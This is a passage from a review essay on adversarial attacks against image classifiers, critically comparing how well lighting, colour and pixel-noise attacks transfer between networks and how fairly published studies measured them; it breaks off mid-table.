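The other two pairs involve figures that look like a spreadsheet error. The four success rates on VGG-19 are 18.97%, 19.97%, 20.97% and 21.97%, rising by exactly one point each time, and the third is supposed to be for an attack on VGG-19 itself. The comparison on the remaining pairs is also somewhat unfair to ALA, because an attack that stops early doesn't alter photographs that the source model already misclassified. Still, momentum noise also did better in the later table, where the versions apparently ran for the full 100 steps. At a similar LPIPS, it transferred two to three times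 as often as lightness edits.

The first version of the ALA paper made a stronger claim about how well light edits transfer. Its abstract said that norm-bounded examples "usually have poor transferability" because they are high-frequency, and it presented strong transfer as one of ALA's main advantages. That version compared ALA with only two pixel attacks, PGD at 2/255 and C&W. The later version added MI-FGSM, which nearly matched ALA. Its abstract drops the claim about transfer. It still calls norm-bounded noise high-frequency, but concludes only that denoising can defend against it and that it is hard to produce in the physical world.

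### Fifty objects in real light

A lightness curve is easier to imitate with lamps than pixel noise is, and Huang and colleagues tried imitating one for each of 50 objects. They photographed each object, computed an ALA image using a simpler curve with 16 pieces and no random start, and arranged real lights until the scene looked similar to that image. They then took a second photograph from the same position. ResNet-50 misclassified 80% of the new photographs. In their example, a cup on a desk, the main difference is that the shadows of the cup and some bookshelves are darker.

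ResNet-50 was also the source model, so the test is not evidence of transfer between models. The test also did not include photographs of the objects under arbitrary new lighting, which would have shown how many of the errors came from the particular light that ALA chose. It does show that some lightness edits still work when recreated by hand in a real room.

### Vignettes, exposure and X-rays

Three other studies change brightness by multiplying each pixel by some factor. Vignetting is the darkening towards the corners that lenses cause in many photographs, and Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, turned it into an attack. They multiply each pixel by three factors. The first is

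A = 1 / (1 + (r/f)²)²

where r is the pixel's distance from the centre and f is the focal length, so a pixel at r = f/2 keeps 64% of its brightness. The second factor falls in a straight line with distance, and the third imitates a tilted camera. One version of the attack adjusts only four numbers. The other lets the second factor vary at every pixel, with a penalty near the centre for departing from a natural vignette. It can take up to 40 steps of 0.0125, so a pixel could lose about half its brightness.

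In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their attack makes several copies of a photograph at different exposures and blends them, with a separate weight for every copy at every pixel. To avoid noisy results, it blends coarse shading and fine detail separately, using a stack of layers called a Laplacian pyramid. A more flexible version replaces each weight with a small filter that also mixes in neighbouring pixels.

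The third attack adds a bias field, a gradual unevenness in brightness that can arise when a medical image is taken. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) used it against networks that distinguish chest X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones. The field is a polynomial of degree up to ten in the pixel's coordinates, which the attack can also warp slightly.

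All three studies ran MI-FGSM for comparison. The table shows average success rates on unseen models, calculated from the studies' results. DEV contains ImageNet-style photographs, and CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet contain small photographs.

| Attack and images | Noise limit | MI-FGSM | Smoother light attack | More flexible light attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignetting, DEV | Not stated | 14.6% | 5.0% | 21.3% |
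| Vignetting, CIFAR-10 | Not stated | 11.1% | 2.7% | 21.8% |
| Vignetting, Tiny ImageNet | Not stated | 15.2% | 7.2% | 28.3% |
| Exposure, retinas | 32/255 | 18.7% | 9.0% | 59.7% |
| Bias field, chest X-rays | About 25/255 | 0.2% | 12.4% | – |

In the first four rows, the smoother attack transfers worse than momentum noise (MI-FGSM) and the more flexible one transfers better. We would expect the reverse if having few controls helped an attack by preventing it from overfitting. The four-number vignette was often too weak to fool its source model, succeeding on 9% to 21% of the DEV photographs. The flexible vignette beat MI-FGSM on 35 of the 36 pairs, but the paper doesn't state a noise limit for MI-FGSM, so we can't tell how strong that attack was. The paper also gives conflicting success rates on DEV for examples made on ResNet-50, with 37% to 41% in the text and 20% to 24% in the table.

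Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing directly. Blending the exposures without a pyramid let the brightness vary almost like noise, and the attack had an average transfer rate of 58.0%. Adding a three-level pyramid cut this to 9.0%, although the attack still fooled its source models at least 98% of the time. Plain I-FGSM averaged 29.2% in the same test.

The smoothed images also stayed much closer to the originals, which could explain part of the drop. They scored at least 0.97 on SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical, while the flexible attack's images scored at most 0.70. The flexible attack is also a doubtful example of a change in exposure, because its filters can blur and sharpen the image, which a camera's exposure setting can't do.

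The X-ray study gives the clearest evidence that smooth changes of light transfer better than pixel noise. The bias field fooled its source models on only 34% to 39% of images but had a transfer rate of 12.4%, while MI-FGSM fooled its source models on at least 94% and hardly ever transferred. Tian and colleagues conclude that the noise is fitted to one network, while smooth changes expose a weakness that several networks share.

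However, MI-FGSM's rate of 0.2% at a limit of about 25/255 is hard to believe, since it reached 32% at 4/255 in the comparison with ALA. The noise may have been far smaller than the limit allowed. On ResNet-50, MI-FGSM's score on the image-quality measure BRISQUE was 30.06, close to the 30.11 of C&W, an attack that searches for a small change. Tian and colleagues ran the noise attacks with a software package's default settings, which would explain the rates if those settings shrank each perturbation to the smallest size that worked.

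The study's best evidence that smoothness helps transfer comes from a different test, which removed the lowest-degree terms of the polynomial. These terms describe the broadest changes in brightness, such as one side of the X-ray being lighter than the other. Without the three lowest degrees, success on the source models fell by about half, from 35.1% to 16.8%, while transfer fell by nearly three-quarters, from 14.5% to 4.0%. Broad changes therefore contributed more to transfer than to the attack on the source models, as expected if networks share the coarse part of their gradients. Removing these changes probably also weakened the attack overall, so shared gradients would explain only part of the fall in transfer.

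X-rays may also be a special case. Pneumonia often appears as pale areas in the lungs, so networks that choose between only two labels could easily learn the same simple brightness cue. Photographs sorted into a thousand classes have no such obvious shared cue.

### Attacks that change colour

Shamsabadi and colleagues argue that small norm-bounded noise has limited success on unseen classifiers and that unrestricted changes transfer better. However, their attack, *ColorFool*, doesn't test changes of light. It changes only the a and b colour channels and leaves lightness as it was, according to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks. In tests by Huang and colleagues, *ColorFool* transferred less often than MI-FGSM.

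ACE changes lightness when its red, green and blue curves move together, and colour when they move apart. Its average of 50.9% was the best in the ALA comparison, but Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found it much weaker in *Natural Color Fool*. On six of the same pairs of networks, ACE averaged 22.0% in their tests, compared with 46.7% in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The lower figure even includes photographs that the networks misclassified without any attack. ColorFool's averages in the two sets of tests were much closer, at 27.5% and 20.6%, so the two teams probably ran ACE at different strengths.

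Natural Color Fool, or NCF, gives a photograph a new but realistic palette. A segmentation network first finds regions such as sky, grass or cars. For each type of region, the attack draws colours from a library built from real photographs, with 20 sets of colours for each of 150 types. It combines the choices into one target palette and maps every pixel by

x′ = M(x − μ) + μ′

where x holds the pixel's three Lab values, μ is the photograph's average colour and μ′ is the new average. The 3 × 3 matrix M stretches and mixes the channels so that the spread of colours also matches the target. NCF tries 50 random palettes, keeps the one that does most harm to the source model, and then adjusts M slightly with MI-FGSM. It repeats all this ten times and keeps the best result.

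Images that NCF recoloured using ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 in 72.1% of cases and MobileNet-v2 in 72.7%. ACE, another colour attack, reached 26.0% and 27.2%, and the two networks misclassified 11.4% and 12.8% of the original photographs. NCF is clearly stronger than the five other colour attacks in the comparison, but Yuan and colleagues did not include pixel noise in it, so their results don't show whether recolouring works better than pixel noise.

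NCF's matrix also acts on the L channel, so some of its success could come from changes of light. One defence that Yuan and colleagues tested can help check this. It converts each image to greyscale before VGG-19 classifies it, which removes colour but keeps most of the lightness. The conversion raises VGG-19's error on unaltered photographs from 11.4% to 26.7%, so the table includes only images that VGG-19 would have classified correctly without the attack, on the assumption that its existing errors remain. The source model is Inception-v3.

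SAE randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image until the source model misclassifies it. cAdv recolours the image with a colourising network, and ReColorAdv moves all pixels of one colour to the same new colour.

| Attack | VGG-19, colour image | VGG-19, greyscale image |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 52% | 15% |
| SAE | 39% | 9% |
| ColorFool | 23% | 6% |
| ACE | 14% | 6% |
| cAdv | 14% | 2% |
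| ReColorAdv | 10% | 11% |

NCF loses about 70% of its effect when the colour is removed. The remaining effect is larger than the 6% for ColorFool, which doesn't change lightness, so lightness may contribute a little to NCF. Only ReColorAdv isn't weakened by greyscale. It works in a colour space that includes lightness and may change lightness as much as hue. None of these attacks was designed to fool a greyscale classifier, so the right-hand column doesn't show how well an attack on lightness could do.

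Other defences did not weaken NCF. Yuan and colleagues report that JPEG compression and two networks meant to clean images raised the attack's success rate against VGG-19 from 58% to between 63% and 74%. But the defences also caused errors on unaltered photographs. With the same correction, the rates are 55% to 63% with a defence and 52% without, so the defences may have helped the attack slightly and didn't stop it. The three defences target noise-like changes, so they would remove little of a new palette.

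Much of NCF's transfer comes from choosing a palette, without any fine adjustment to the source model. A reduced version of the attack only picked the most harmful of 50 random palettes. With Inception-v3 as the source, it fooled eight unseen networks on 34.3% of images on average, compared with 46.8% for the full attack and an error rate of 11.1% on the original images. The reduced version therefore produced about 65% of the full attack's effect on unseen models, but only about half of its effect on Inception-v3. It still uses the source model to pick the worst palette, so it is not quite a random control. Still, as with ALA's random start, a large and unfamiliar change to the whole image fools many networks even when the attacker has hardly fitted it to any of them.

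## Whether light and pixel noise have been compared on equal terms

Few studies have held changes of light and pixel noise to the same limit. In the ALA comparison, momentum noise had to stay within 4/255 while the lightness edits had no pixel limit, and the transfer tests on rendered objects and relit faces did not include pixel noise. Some comparisons also use weak baselines, a problem Wang and colleagues found among pixel attacks. So the published rankings may mostly reflect how large a change researchers allowed each attack and which baselines they chose.

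Defenders of light attacks can reply that a pixel limit is only a stand-in for what people notice. If viewers accept a dimmer photograph as natural, a large change of light is a fair attack, however much it changes the pixel values. To test this argument, we need a way to tell when a change of light and a pattern of noise are equally large.

### A grey image, 20% brighter

If a 224 by 224 colour image is uniform grey, with every value at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, brightening it by 20% adds 0.1 to each value. That is 25.5 steps out of 255, above the usual limit of 16. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the Euclidean length of the change is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. Noise that moves every value by the full 16/255 has a length of about 24.3. This fairly modest brightening is therefore about 1.6 times as large as the strongest noise the pixel benchmark allows, whether measured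 by the largest change to any value or by Euclidean length.

A limit of 16/255 would allow at most 12.5% brightening, and a limit of 4/255 would allow about 3%. Noise as large as the 20% brightening would move every value by 25.5 steps and cover the picture in heavy grain.

Matching light attacks and pixel noise by pixel norm favours noise, because it rules out the large, smooth changes that a light attack depends on. Zeng and colleagues compared attacks under a pixel limit, and changes of light did badly even against the model used to create them.

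### One limit, very different noise

Limiting the maximum change per pixel doesn't put even two noise attacks on equal terms. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, ran 23 transfer attacks and plain PGD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, all with a limit of 16/255, and measured how much each attack changed the images. The table shows six of these attacks, with ResNet-50 as the source model. The success rates are averages over four unseen models (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer). The third column shows the root-mean-square change, calculated from their PSNR figures, which express the same quantity on a logarithmic scale.

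| Attack at 16/255 | Mean success on unseen models | Change, in steps out of 255 | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3% | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| MI (momentum) | 62.8% | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| DI (resizing and padding) | 76.2% | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| RFA (adversarially trained source) | 75.2% | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 |
| BIA (trained generator) | 83.4% | 15.0 | 0.537 | 0.400 |
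| CDA (trained generator) | 94.6% | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 |

BIA's LPIPS is more than twice PGD's, although both attacks are held to the same limit. Almost all 23 attacks changed the images more than PGD did on all five measures Zhao and colleagues used, and they conclude that there may be a trade-off between transfer and stealth. In a small user study, ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of attacked images, and the generator attacks ranked as the least stealthy.

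But visibility can't fully explain why some attacks transfer better than others. DI changed the images hardly more than PGD, yet it fooled the unseen models 22 percentage points more often. So the design of an attack matters even when the size of the change is nearly fixed.

DI's result also shows that momentum noise (MI), which the ALA, vignetting, exposure and X-ray studies all used, is a poor baseline for judging light. Momentum pushes most pixels close to the limit, which makes the noise more visible, and here it transferred less well than DI. If a study matched light and noise by LPIPS, replacing MI with DI would probably make the noise transfer better at the same visibility. However, DI needed more computation, with five altered copies at each of 50 steps, compared with ten gradients for MI.

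People's ratings vary just as widely under a single limit on pixel change. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, asked 127 people to rate how altered a picture looked, on a scale from 0 to 3. No pixel value in the altered images changed by more than 0.05, or about 13 steps. The table gives the share of ratings that were "not altered" or "slightly visible".

| Attack | Rated unaltered or slightly visible |
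|---|---|
| Square Attack | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 27.23% |
| ECLIPSE | 62.55% |
| SimBA-DCT | 82.34% |

All four are query attacks, so the study doesn't test transfer, but it does offer evidence on whether smooth changes are harder to see. SimBA-DCT, the least visible attack, mostly alters low frequencies. Yet when Panebianco and colleagues compared ECLIPSE with and without its blurring step, more than half of the participants found the blurred version more visible. Smoothness therefore doesn't reliably hide a perturbation, at least when the perturbation is still a pattern laid over the picture. The researchers leave changes of brightness and contrast to future work.

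### Measures that disagree about light

An obvious alternative is to match attacks by an automatic measure of image quality. The choice of measure then makes an enormous difference.

SSIM, a widely used one, compares two images patch by patch and multiplies three scores, for average brightness, contrast and structure. Suppose we dim a photograph by multiplying every pixel value by k. The structure score stays at 1. Each of the other two becomes 2k/(1 + k²), if we ignore two small constants in the formula, so

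SSIM ≈ (2k / (1 + k²))²

Dimming by 20% (k = 0.8) gives an SSIM of about 0.95, while PGD at 16/255 scored 0.714. To work out how far someone could dim a photograph before the change counts as equal to PGD's noise, we can assume that the photograph has some pure white pixels and a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5.

| What has to match | Dimming allowed |
|---|---|
| Limit on any pixel value (16/255) | 6% |
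| Root-mean-square change (10 steps) | 8% |
| SSIM (0.714) | 45% |

The same noise is thus equivalent to a barely noticeable dimming by one measure and to the loss of nearly half of every pixel value by another. The same conflict appears in real data, where RFA, whose noise is smooth, had the best SSIM of all 24 attacks but the second-worst PSNR.

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used SSIM alongside a maximum limit to judge transfer attacks. This works better for comparing noise attacks with each other than for comparing noise with light. Mantiuk (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 measures against known properties of human sight and found that SSIM puts too much weight on fine detail. SSIM therefore probably overstates how bad grain looks, which makes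 the 45% figure too generous to light.

LPIPS, the measure that light studies use most, does fairly well on ordinary distortions. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues, 2020) compares measures with people's choices of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS matched 69.5% of those choices, and MS-SSIM, a multi-scale version of SSIM, matched 63.3%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time.

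Bhardwaj and colleagues also found LPIPS too insensitive to fog and to changes in overall contrast, which matters when comparing changes of light with pixel noise. They took photographs from ImageNet-C, a set with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths, and asked how much random noise would give the same score as each corruption. LPIPS equated fog with weaker noise than the two other measures did, although fog was visible at a glance even at its lowest strength. The team suspects that the classifier features inside LPIPS are insensitive to such changes because a classifier needs to be, but says these results are not conclusive.

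If they are right, matching images by LPIPS favours light. ALA's images had more than twice the LPIPS of those with momentum noise, and the real difference in visibility could have been even larger. But the bias could be smaller for adversarial light than for fog, because light changes chosen to disturb a classifier's features may also disturb the features LPIPS uses.

LPIPS also responds differently to lightness and colour. *Chroma Clues* (2026) reports that noise in a lightness channel raised LPIPS about four times as much as equal noise in a colour channel. If this carries over to smooth edits, an attack can change a photograph's colour much more than its lightness for the same LPIPS score.

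Scores computed without the original image, such as BRISQUE and NIQE, usually measure particular faults such as blur, sensor noise or compression. They can't detect that a room used to be brighter, so they should rate changes of light better than pixel noise. In practice, two of them gave opposite results on whether ALA or momentum noise looked better.

There is no good reason to treat any one of these measures as neutral. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared the point at which people first notice a transformation with the point that several measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, predict. No measure reproduced all the human thresholds, or even the order of people's sensitivity to the transformations.

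### Do viewers accept the large changes?

Large changes to an image are defended on the grounds that they look natural to people, and the direct test of this is to ask people. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six unrestricted attacks this way. They gathered complete ratings from 346 people who had passed tests of colour vision and comprehension. Each person saw a mix of 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To pass, an attack's images had to have an average rating within 0.2 of the real photographs' average.

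All six attacks failed by a wide margin. Natural Color Fool, the strong colour attack, averaged −1.69, while real photographs in the same session averaged +1.03. AdvPP, which uses a diffusion model, came closest, with an average of −0.52 against +0.59 for real photographs. However, AdvPP fooled the source model on only 8.1% of images, compared with 92.2% for Natural Color Fool.

These ratings don't show how people would rank changes of light against pixel noise. The study tested recolouring and diffusion attacks, but no relighting, lightness edits or norm-bounded noise, and people may well accept a dim photograph as unaltered even if they reject a red lizard. All the attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which may have required cruder changes than fooling an ordinary network would. The raters also knew that some pictures were altered and were looking for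 signs of it.

The word "accept" also covers two standards. An adversarial example needs people to still see the original content, as they would in a badly recoloured picture of a dog. The defence of large changes mostly holds by that standard. Fazlija and colleagues use a stricter one, which is that people can't tell altered images from real ones. This matters when an attacker has to get an image past a suspicious moderator, and the defence fails this test for every attack they tried. Light studies that claim their images look natural are usually claiming to meet the stricter standard, but they show at most that people still recognise the content.

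The rank correlation between people's ratings and 15 automatic measures that compare an altered image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM, rarely exceeded 0.3. The highest was 0.459, for TOPIQ on a simple attack that shifts hue and saturation. For Natural Color Fool, no measure exceeded 0.149.

Noise in the ratings probably explains some of the weak correlation. Natural Color Fool's 3,050 ratings covered 1,839 images, fewer than two per image, and no measure could correlate strongly with averages that rough. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation was still only 0.097. Measures that compare whole sets of images did no better. Their combined ranking put Natural Color Fool first, although people had rated it worst.

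OpenAI's GPT-4o was a slightly better substitute when given the same rating task. It consistently flagged images from four of the six attacks and cost about $5 per attack instead of £215. But it rated AdvPP's images as real more than half the time.

Fazlija and colleagues also looked for a link between visibility and transfer. They tested each altered image on four further networks and counted how many it fooled. Within each attack, that count had almost no correlation with the human rating (between −0.16 and +0.08). This may still be compatible with the ALA results, where transfer rose steadily with the size of the change. Strengthening an attack can raise its average transfer even if, at one setting, the images people find most suspicious are not the ones that fool the most networks. There were also too few ratings to reveal a weak link.

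### Equal success on the source model

Matching the attacks by how often they fool the source model ignores how visible the changes are. It is probably the worst option for noise, even though it sounds fair.

Pixel noise fools its source model almost every time, even when the limit on pixel change is very small. Raising the limit further fools the source only slightly more often, but it fools other models much more often. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested several pixel attacks and found that doubling the limit from 8 to 16 intensity levels raised the number of examples that fooled the source by less than 1%, and the number that also fooled a second model by more than 20%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) likewise reports that I-FGSM transferred better at larger limits across 18 ImageNet models.

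If a researcher tunes both attacks until each fools its source model on 95% of images, the noise attack could stop after changing pixels by only a few steps, where it transfers poorly. A light attack with few controls would need drastic lighting to reach 95%, and drastic lighting causes errors on many models. Light would then transfer better, largely because it needs a more drastic change to fool the source model.

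Liu and colleagues apparently counted only the rendered objects that had already fooled the source classifier. This is a milder version of the same fault, because it leaves out more failures for whichever attack fails more often.

### Steps, copies and defences

Even with a fair budget, the rest of the set-up can determine which attack does better. Zhao and colleagues judged only about half of the earlier comparisons between transfer attacks to be fair. In their example, variance tuning used 20 copies of the image at each step and beat DI, which used one, by 68.6% to 65.4%. When DI also used 20 copies, it beat variance tuning by 76.5% to 68.6%.

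Transfer also depends on the number of steps. Momentum attacks transferred best within about ten steps and could get worse after that, while most other iterative attacks needed more steps to peak. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps, giving similar attacks the same settings, and reporting several measures of visibility. The first recommendation applies to attacks that change light, because ALA ran for 100 steps and the face relighting attack for ten, and a single result for either could have been measured before or after the attack's peak.

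The choice of defence can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against the cleaning network NRP, PGD's fine-grained noise succeeded on 78.9% of images and CDA's smoother patterns on 3.9%. Against DiffPure, PGD succeeded on 13.1% and CDA on 62.0%. The exact 3.9% figure is doubtful because it is below NRP's error rate on unaltered images, 9.8%. Zhao and colleagues explain that NRP was trained on smooth perturbations, while DiffPure is built around fine random noise. A paper that tests a smooth change of light only against defences like DiffPure will therefore make such changes look hard to remove, even though a defence trained on them might remove them well.

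### Errors that ordinary light would cause

Bad lighting also causes errors without an attacker, as the random-light control on faces showed, and the error rate can be high. In the ALA study, ResNet-50 misclassified 41% of photographs with artificial lightness faults before fine-tuning. That figure comes from one older network and one set of faults, and the network would have misclassified some of the photographs even without those faults.

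The floor also depends on whether models fail on the same images. Suppose that random light of a certain strength, not optimized to fool either model, makes each of two models fail on 30% of images. If their failures are independent, both fail on 9% of images, and the transfer rate, measured only on images that fooled the first model, is 30%. If they fail on exactly the same images, the transfer rate is 100%.

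Searching over lights makes this problem worse. Suppose each random light has a 10% chance of fooling the source model on a given photograph, independently of the other lights, and the unseen model also has a 10% error rate under random lights. Trying 20 lights and keeping any that works would fool the source on about 88% of photographs, without using gradients. The unseen model's error rate on the selected lights would stay at 10% if its errors were unrelated to the source's, but would rise if both models tended to fail under the same lights, such as dim light or harsh side light.

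A single random light is too weak a control for an attack that tries many lights. A better control tries the same number of random lights on the source model, picks the most harmful one, and tests it on the unseen model. The gap between this control and the full attack shows what the gradient adds. The gap between this control and a single random light shows how far the models share a weakness to the same lighting. Both gaps would have to be measured at several strengths of lighting change, because random lights fool models more often as they get stranger. The second gap can't be calculated from separate success rates for each model, because those rates don't show which images each model got wrong.

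## Whether the advantage of light appears with real lamps, shadows and reflections

An attacker who can't edit the digital file has to change the scene the camera photographs. Supporters of light attacks expect them to work best in this setting, because a camera may lose fine noise but will still record a shadow. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, argue that noise is impractical in the physical world because cameras can hardly capture it from a distance.

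That argument is about whether a change still works after being photographed, which is a separate question from whether it transfers between models. Suppose that noise in a digital file would fool an unseen model on 80% of images, but only a quarter of those successes still work when photographed, leaving 20%. If a change of light would fool the model on 40% and nine-tenths of those successes still work, that leaves 36%. Light would then fool the model more often in photographs, even though it transfers half as well. To separate the two effects, a study has to photograph both light and noise and test the photographs on unseen models. None of the physical studies described here does this, and only two report how often photographs of real adversarial light fooled an unseen model.

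### What a camera does to noise and to light

A camera far from an object averages fine detail. Suppose someone prints a noise pattern and photographs it from so far away that each camera pixel covers a 4 by 4 block of printed pixels. If the noise independently moves each printed value up or down by 16 steps, the average over the block's 16 values typically moves by only 16/√16 = 4 steps. A shadow that darkens all 16 values by 16 steps still darkens the average by 16 steps. Smoother noise would lose less.

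Sensor noise probably matters much less. In the linear approximation, random noise of typical size σ changes a model's loss by about σ‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient. An attack that changes each pixel value by at most ε can change the loss by ε‖g‖₁. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, ‖g‖₁ is about 310 times ‖g‖₂ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so sensor noise with σ equal to ε would change the loss by about 0.3% as much as the attack.

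Exposure control can weaken an attack that uses light. If a lamp brightens the whole scene evenly, an automatic camera can shorten its exposure and cancel most of the change. Nichols and Jasper (2018) point out in *Projecting Trouble* that a camera also adjusts its colour balance in response to projected light, and that a projector can only add light. Exposure control can't easily cancel a shadow or a bright patch on part of an object, which is what most physical light attacks use. These shapes have sharp edges, so they are not purely smooth changes.

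Two groups measured the effect of JPEG compression on their attacks. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, added a circle of light to images of traffic signs, and compression changed the attack's success rates by −6 to +5 percentage points. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the pixel benchmark, saw a larger effect in *RFLA*. Their attack adds a coloured, partly transparent shape that imitates reflected light. A rectangle fooled each of six ordinary networks on about 99% of images, but in their defence tests it succeeded on 70.5% of compressed images and 80.1% of blurred ones.

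JPEG hardly alters a broad patch of colour, so the shape should survive. The loss more likely occurs because RFLA stops searching at the first misclassification, which leaves many images only just over the decision boundary. A small change can then undo the attack, whether the attack uses light or noise.

### Pixel attacks under simulated camera changes

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, compared light attacks with pixel attacks under changes like those a camera causes. They studied face recognition systems that check for printed photographs. Their attack, AdvColor, searches for a colour of room light that makes the check accept a printed photograph as a live face. The search uses the outputs of one model that performs this check, CDCN++, so it is a query attack.

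The researchers compared AdvColor with four pixel-based query attacks, each in two versions, and raised those attacks' norm limits to match the size of AdvColor's changes. On unaltered files, the pixel attacks fooled CDCN++ on 26% to 100% of 200 images. When each attack had to keep working under random changes of brightness, position, rotation and blur, all the pixel attacks failed, while AdvColor still fooled the model on every image.

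This supports the claim that changes of light survive being photographed better than noise does, but only for a weak kind of noise. Cao and colleagues explain that the pixel attacks mostly find images close to the decision boundary, where a random change easily undoes them. The comparison included neither DIM nor CW-EOT, which compute their noise over many altered copies of an image and so should make it more robust. According to Hsiao and colleagues, the printed photographs of Kurakin and colleagues also lost only a little of their success, so noise can survive at least some photography. Zhong and colleagues' objection concerns larger distances, but they did not test noise at any distance.

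### Success on the models that the attacks queried

Several groups report how well an attack worked both on digital images and through a camera. Zhong and colleagues darken a triangle on a traffic sign to imitate a shadow. The AdvCL attack in Hu and Shi's *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022) adds a triangle of reflected light. For comparison, the attack in *STROKE* (2026) doesn't use light and covers about 2% of the image with small occlusions. All the rates in the table are for models that the attack had queried.

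| Attack | Success in files | Success through a camera | Physical sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 98.2% and 90.5% (two networks) | 95% to 100% of video frames | Five videos of speed-limit signs |
| Circle of light | 61% to 99% (four networks, day and night) | All signs fooled | Four signs, day and night |
| AdvColor | 100% | 96% in the best position | Printed faces |
| AdvCL | 87.9% | 83.5% outdoors | 103 images |
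| RFLA rectangle | 99.3% | 81.3% in sunlight, 87.5% with a flashlight | 48 photographs for each light source |
| Occlusions (STROKE) | 99% | 46% | Preliminary test with a phone |

The light attacks kept most of their success in the physical tests, while the occlusions lost more than half of theirs. These differences aren't exact measures of how much the camera weakened each attack, because the physical tests mostly used far fewer objects than the digital ones, and often different kinds. The frame counts also make the samples look larger than they are. Zhong and colleagues filmed one sign outdoors for 220 frames and four signs indoors for 100 frames each, but neighbouring frames of the same sign are nearly the same picture. Hsiao and colleagues first tuned their light simulator on a short video of each real sign, so their four successes show what an attacker can do after studying the scene.

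Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Hsiao and colleagues tested their images on a network that the search had not queried, so these results can't show transfer. The earlier tests of ALA's 50 relit objects and the volunteer under a lamp can't show it either.

Ordinary light may also explain many of the errors. Nichols and Jasper projected a small coloured square onto toy figurines, one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used a search to adjust the square while a camera fed each new picture to a ResNet-38. They also photographed the figurines under plain white light and with a randomly placed square. None of this lighting affected the results for four of the figurines. The table gives the model's average probability for the correct label on the other six.

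| Light on the figurine | Mean probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| Room light only | 0.98 |
| Plain white light | 0.34 |
| White light with a random square | 0.33 |
| White light with an optimised square | 0.32 |

Plain white light produced about 97% of the drop. The last row probably understates the attack slightly, because it seems to average all 200 photographs from the search, including early guesses, but most of the drop clearly came from switching on the projector. Nichols and Jasper also tested the photographs on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and its top prediction changed when they added light. They report no scores, and so no transfer rate, because that model had no labels matching the figurines.

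The shadow results support the same conclusion. When Zhong and colleagues retrained their two networks on images with random shadows, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 59% on one and from 90% to 74% on the other. Part of the original weakness apparently came from too little training on images with shadows.

### Reflected light on ten unseen networks

Hu and Shi took images that had fooled ResNet-50 and tested them on ten other networks without further queries. Seven were ordinary convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet, and three were ResNet-50 variants that they describe as robust. They tested both images with simulated light and photographs of real objects under real light. The averages below come from their results.

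| Unseen networks | Simulated light | Real light, photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary networks | 62.3% | 98.5% |
| Three "robust" variants | 51.3% | 81.4% |

The attack transferred much better through a camera than in image files, probably because the photographs were harder to classify even without the attack. A camera shouldn't make a light pattern computed on ResNet-50 work better against AlexNet. The result looks like the strongest evidence in the literature that real light transfers, but it is probably weaker than it looks.

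Hu and Shi seem to have tested the unseen networks on the outdoor photographs in which AdvCL fooled ResNet-50, which were 86 of 103 (83.5%). The success rates on photographs for the seven ordinary networks all match whole numbers out of 86, such as 84 for ResNet-101. The rates for the three robust variants don't, so Hu and Shi may have used a different set of photographs for those networks. The outdoor test used only street signs, and the attack was designed for low light, so a network that does poorly on dark pictures of street signs would get nearly all of them wrong with or without the attack. Hu and Shi don't report how the unseen networks classified the same signs without the added light.

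The study includes a random-light control, but only on ResNet-50. At the strength chosen for the physical tests, random triangles of light fooled the network on 79.9% of images and optimised triangles on 87.9%. Optimised simulated light fooled each of the ten unseen networks less often than random light fooled ResNet-50. The control and the test on unseen networks may have used light of different strengths, and the control may have tried many random triangles on each image. Even so, light this strong has most of its effect on ResNet-50 without a careful search, and the same could easily be true for other networks.

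The comparison with other attacks is also limited. Hu and Shi compare their outdoor success rate of 83.5% with 77.4% for an earlier attack that used a laser beam, but both figures are for the attacked model. They did not test stickers, patches or pixel noise on the unseen networks.

### Reflected light against patches

RFLA has the better comparison for image files. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNeXt-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, and tested them on five unseen convolutional networks. They also ran two patch attacks on the same images, and an attack that draws a thin curve. Of the patch attacks, TPA pastes patches of texture onto the image, and DAPatch optimises both the pattern and the outline of a patch.

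| Attack | ResNeXt-50 (source) | Mean on five unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Thin curve | 72.7% | 18.1% |
| RFLA, line | 75.7% | 18.3% |
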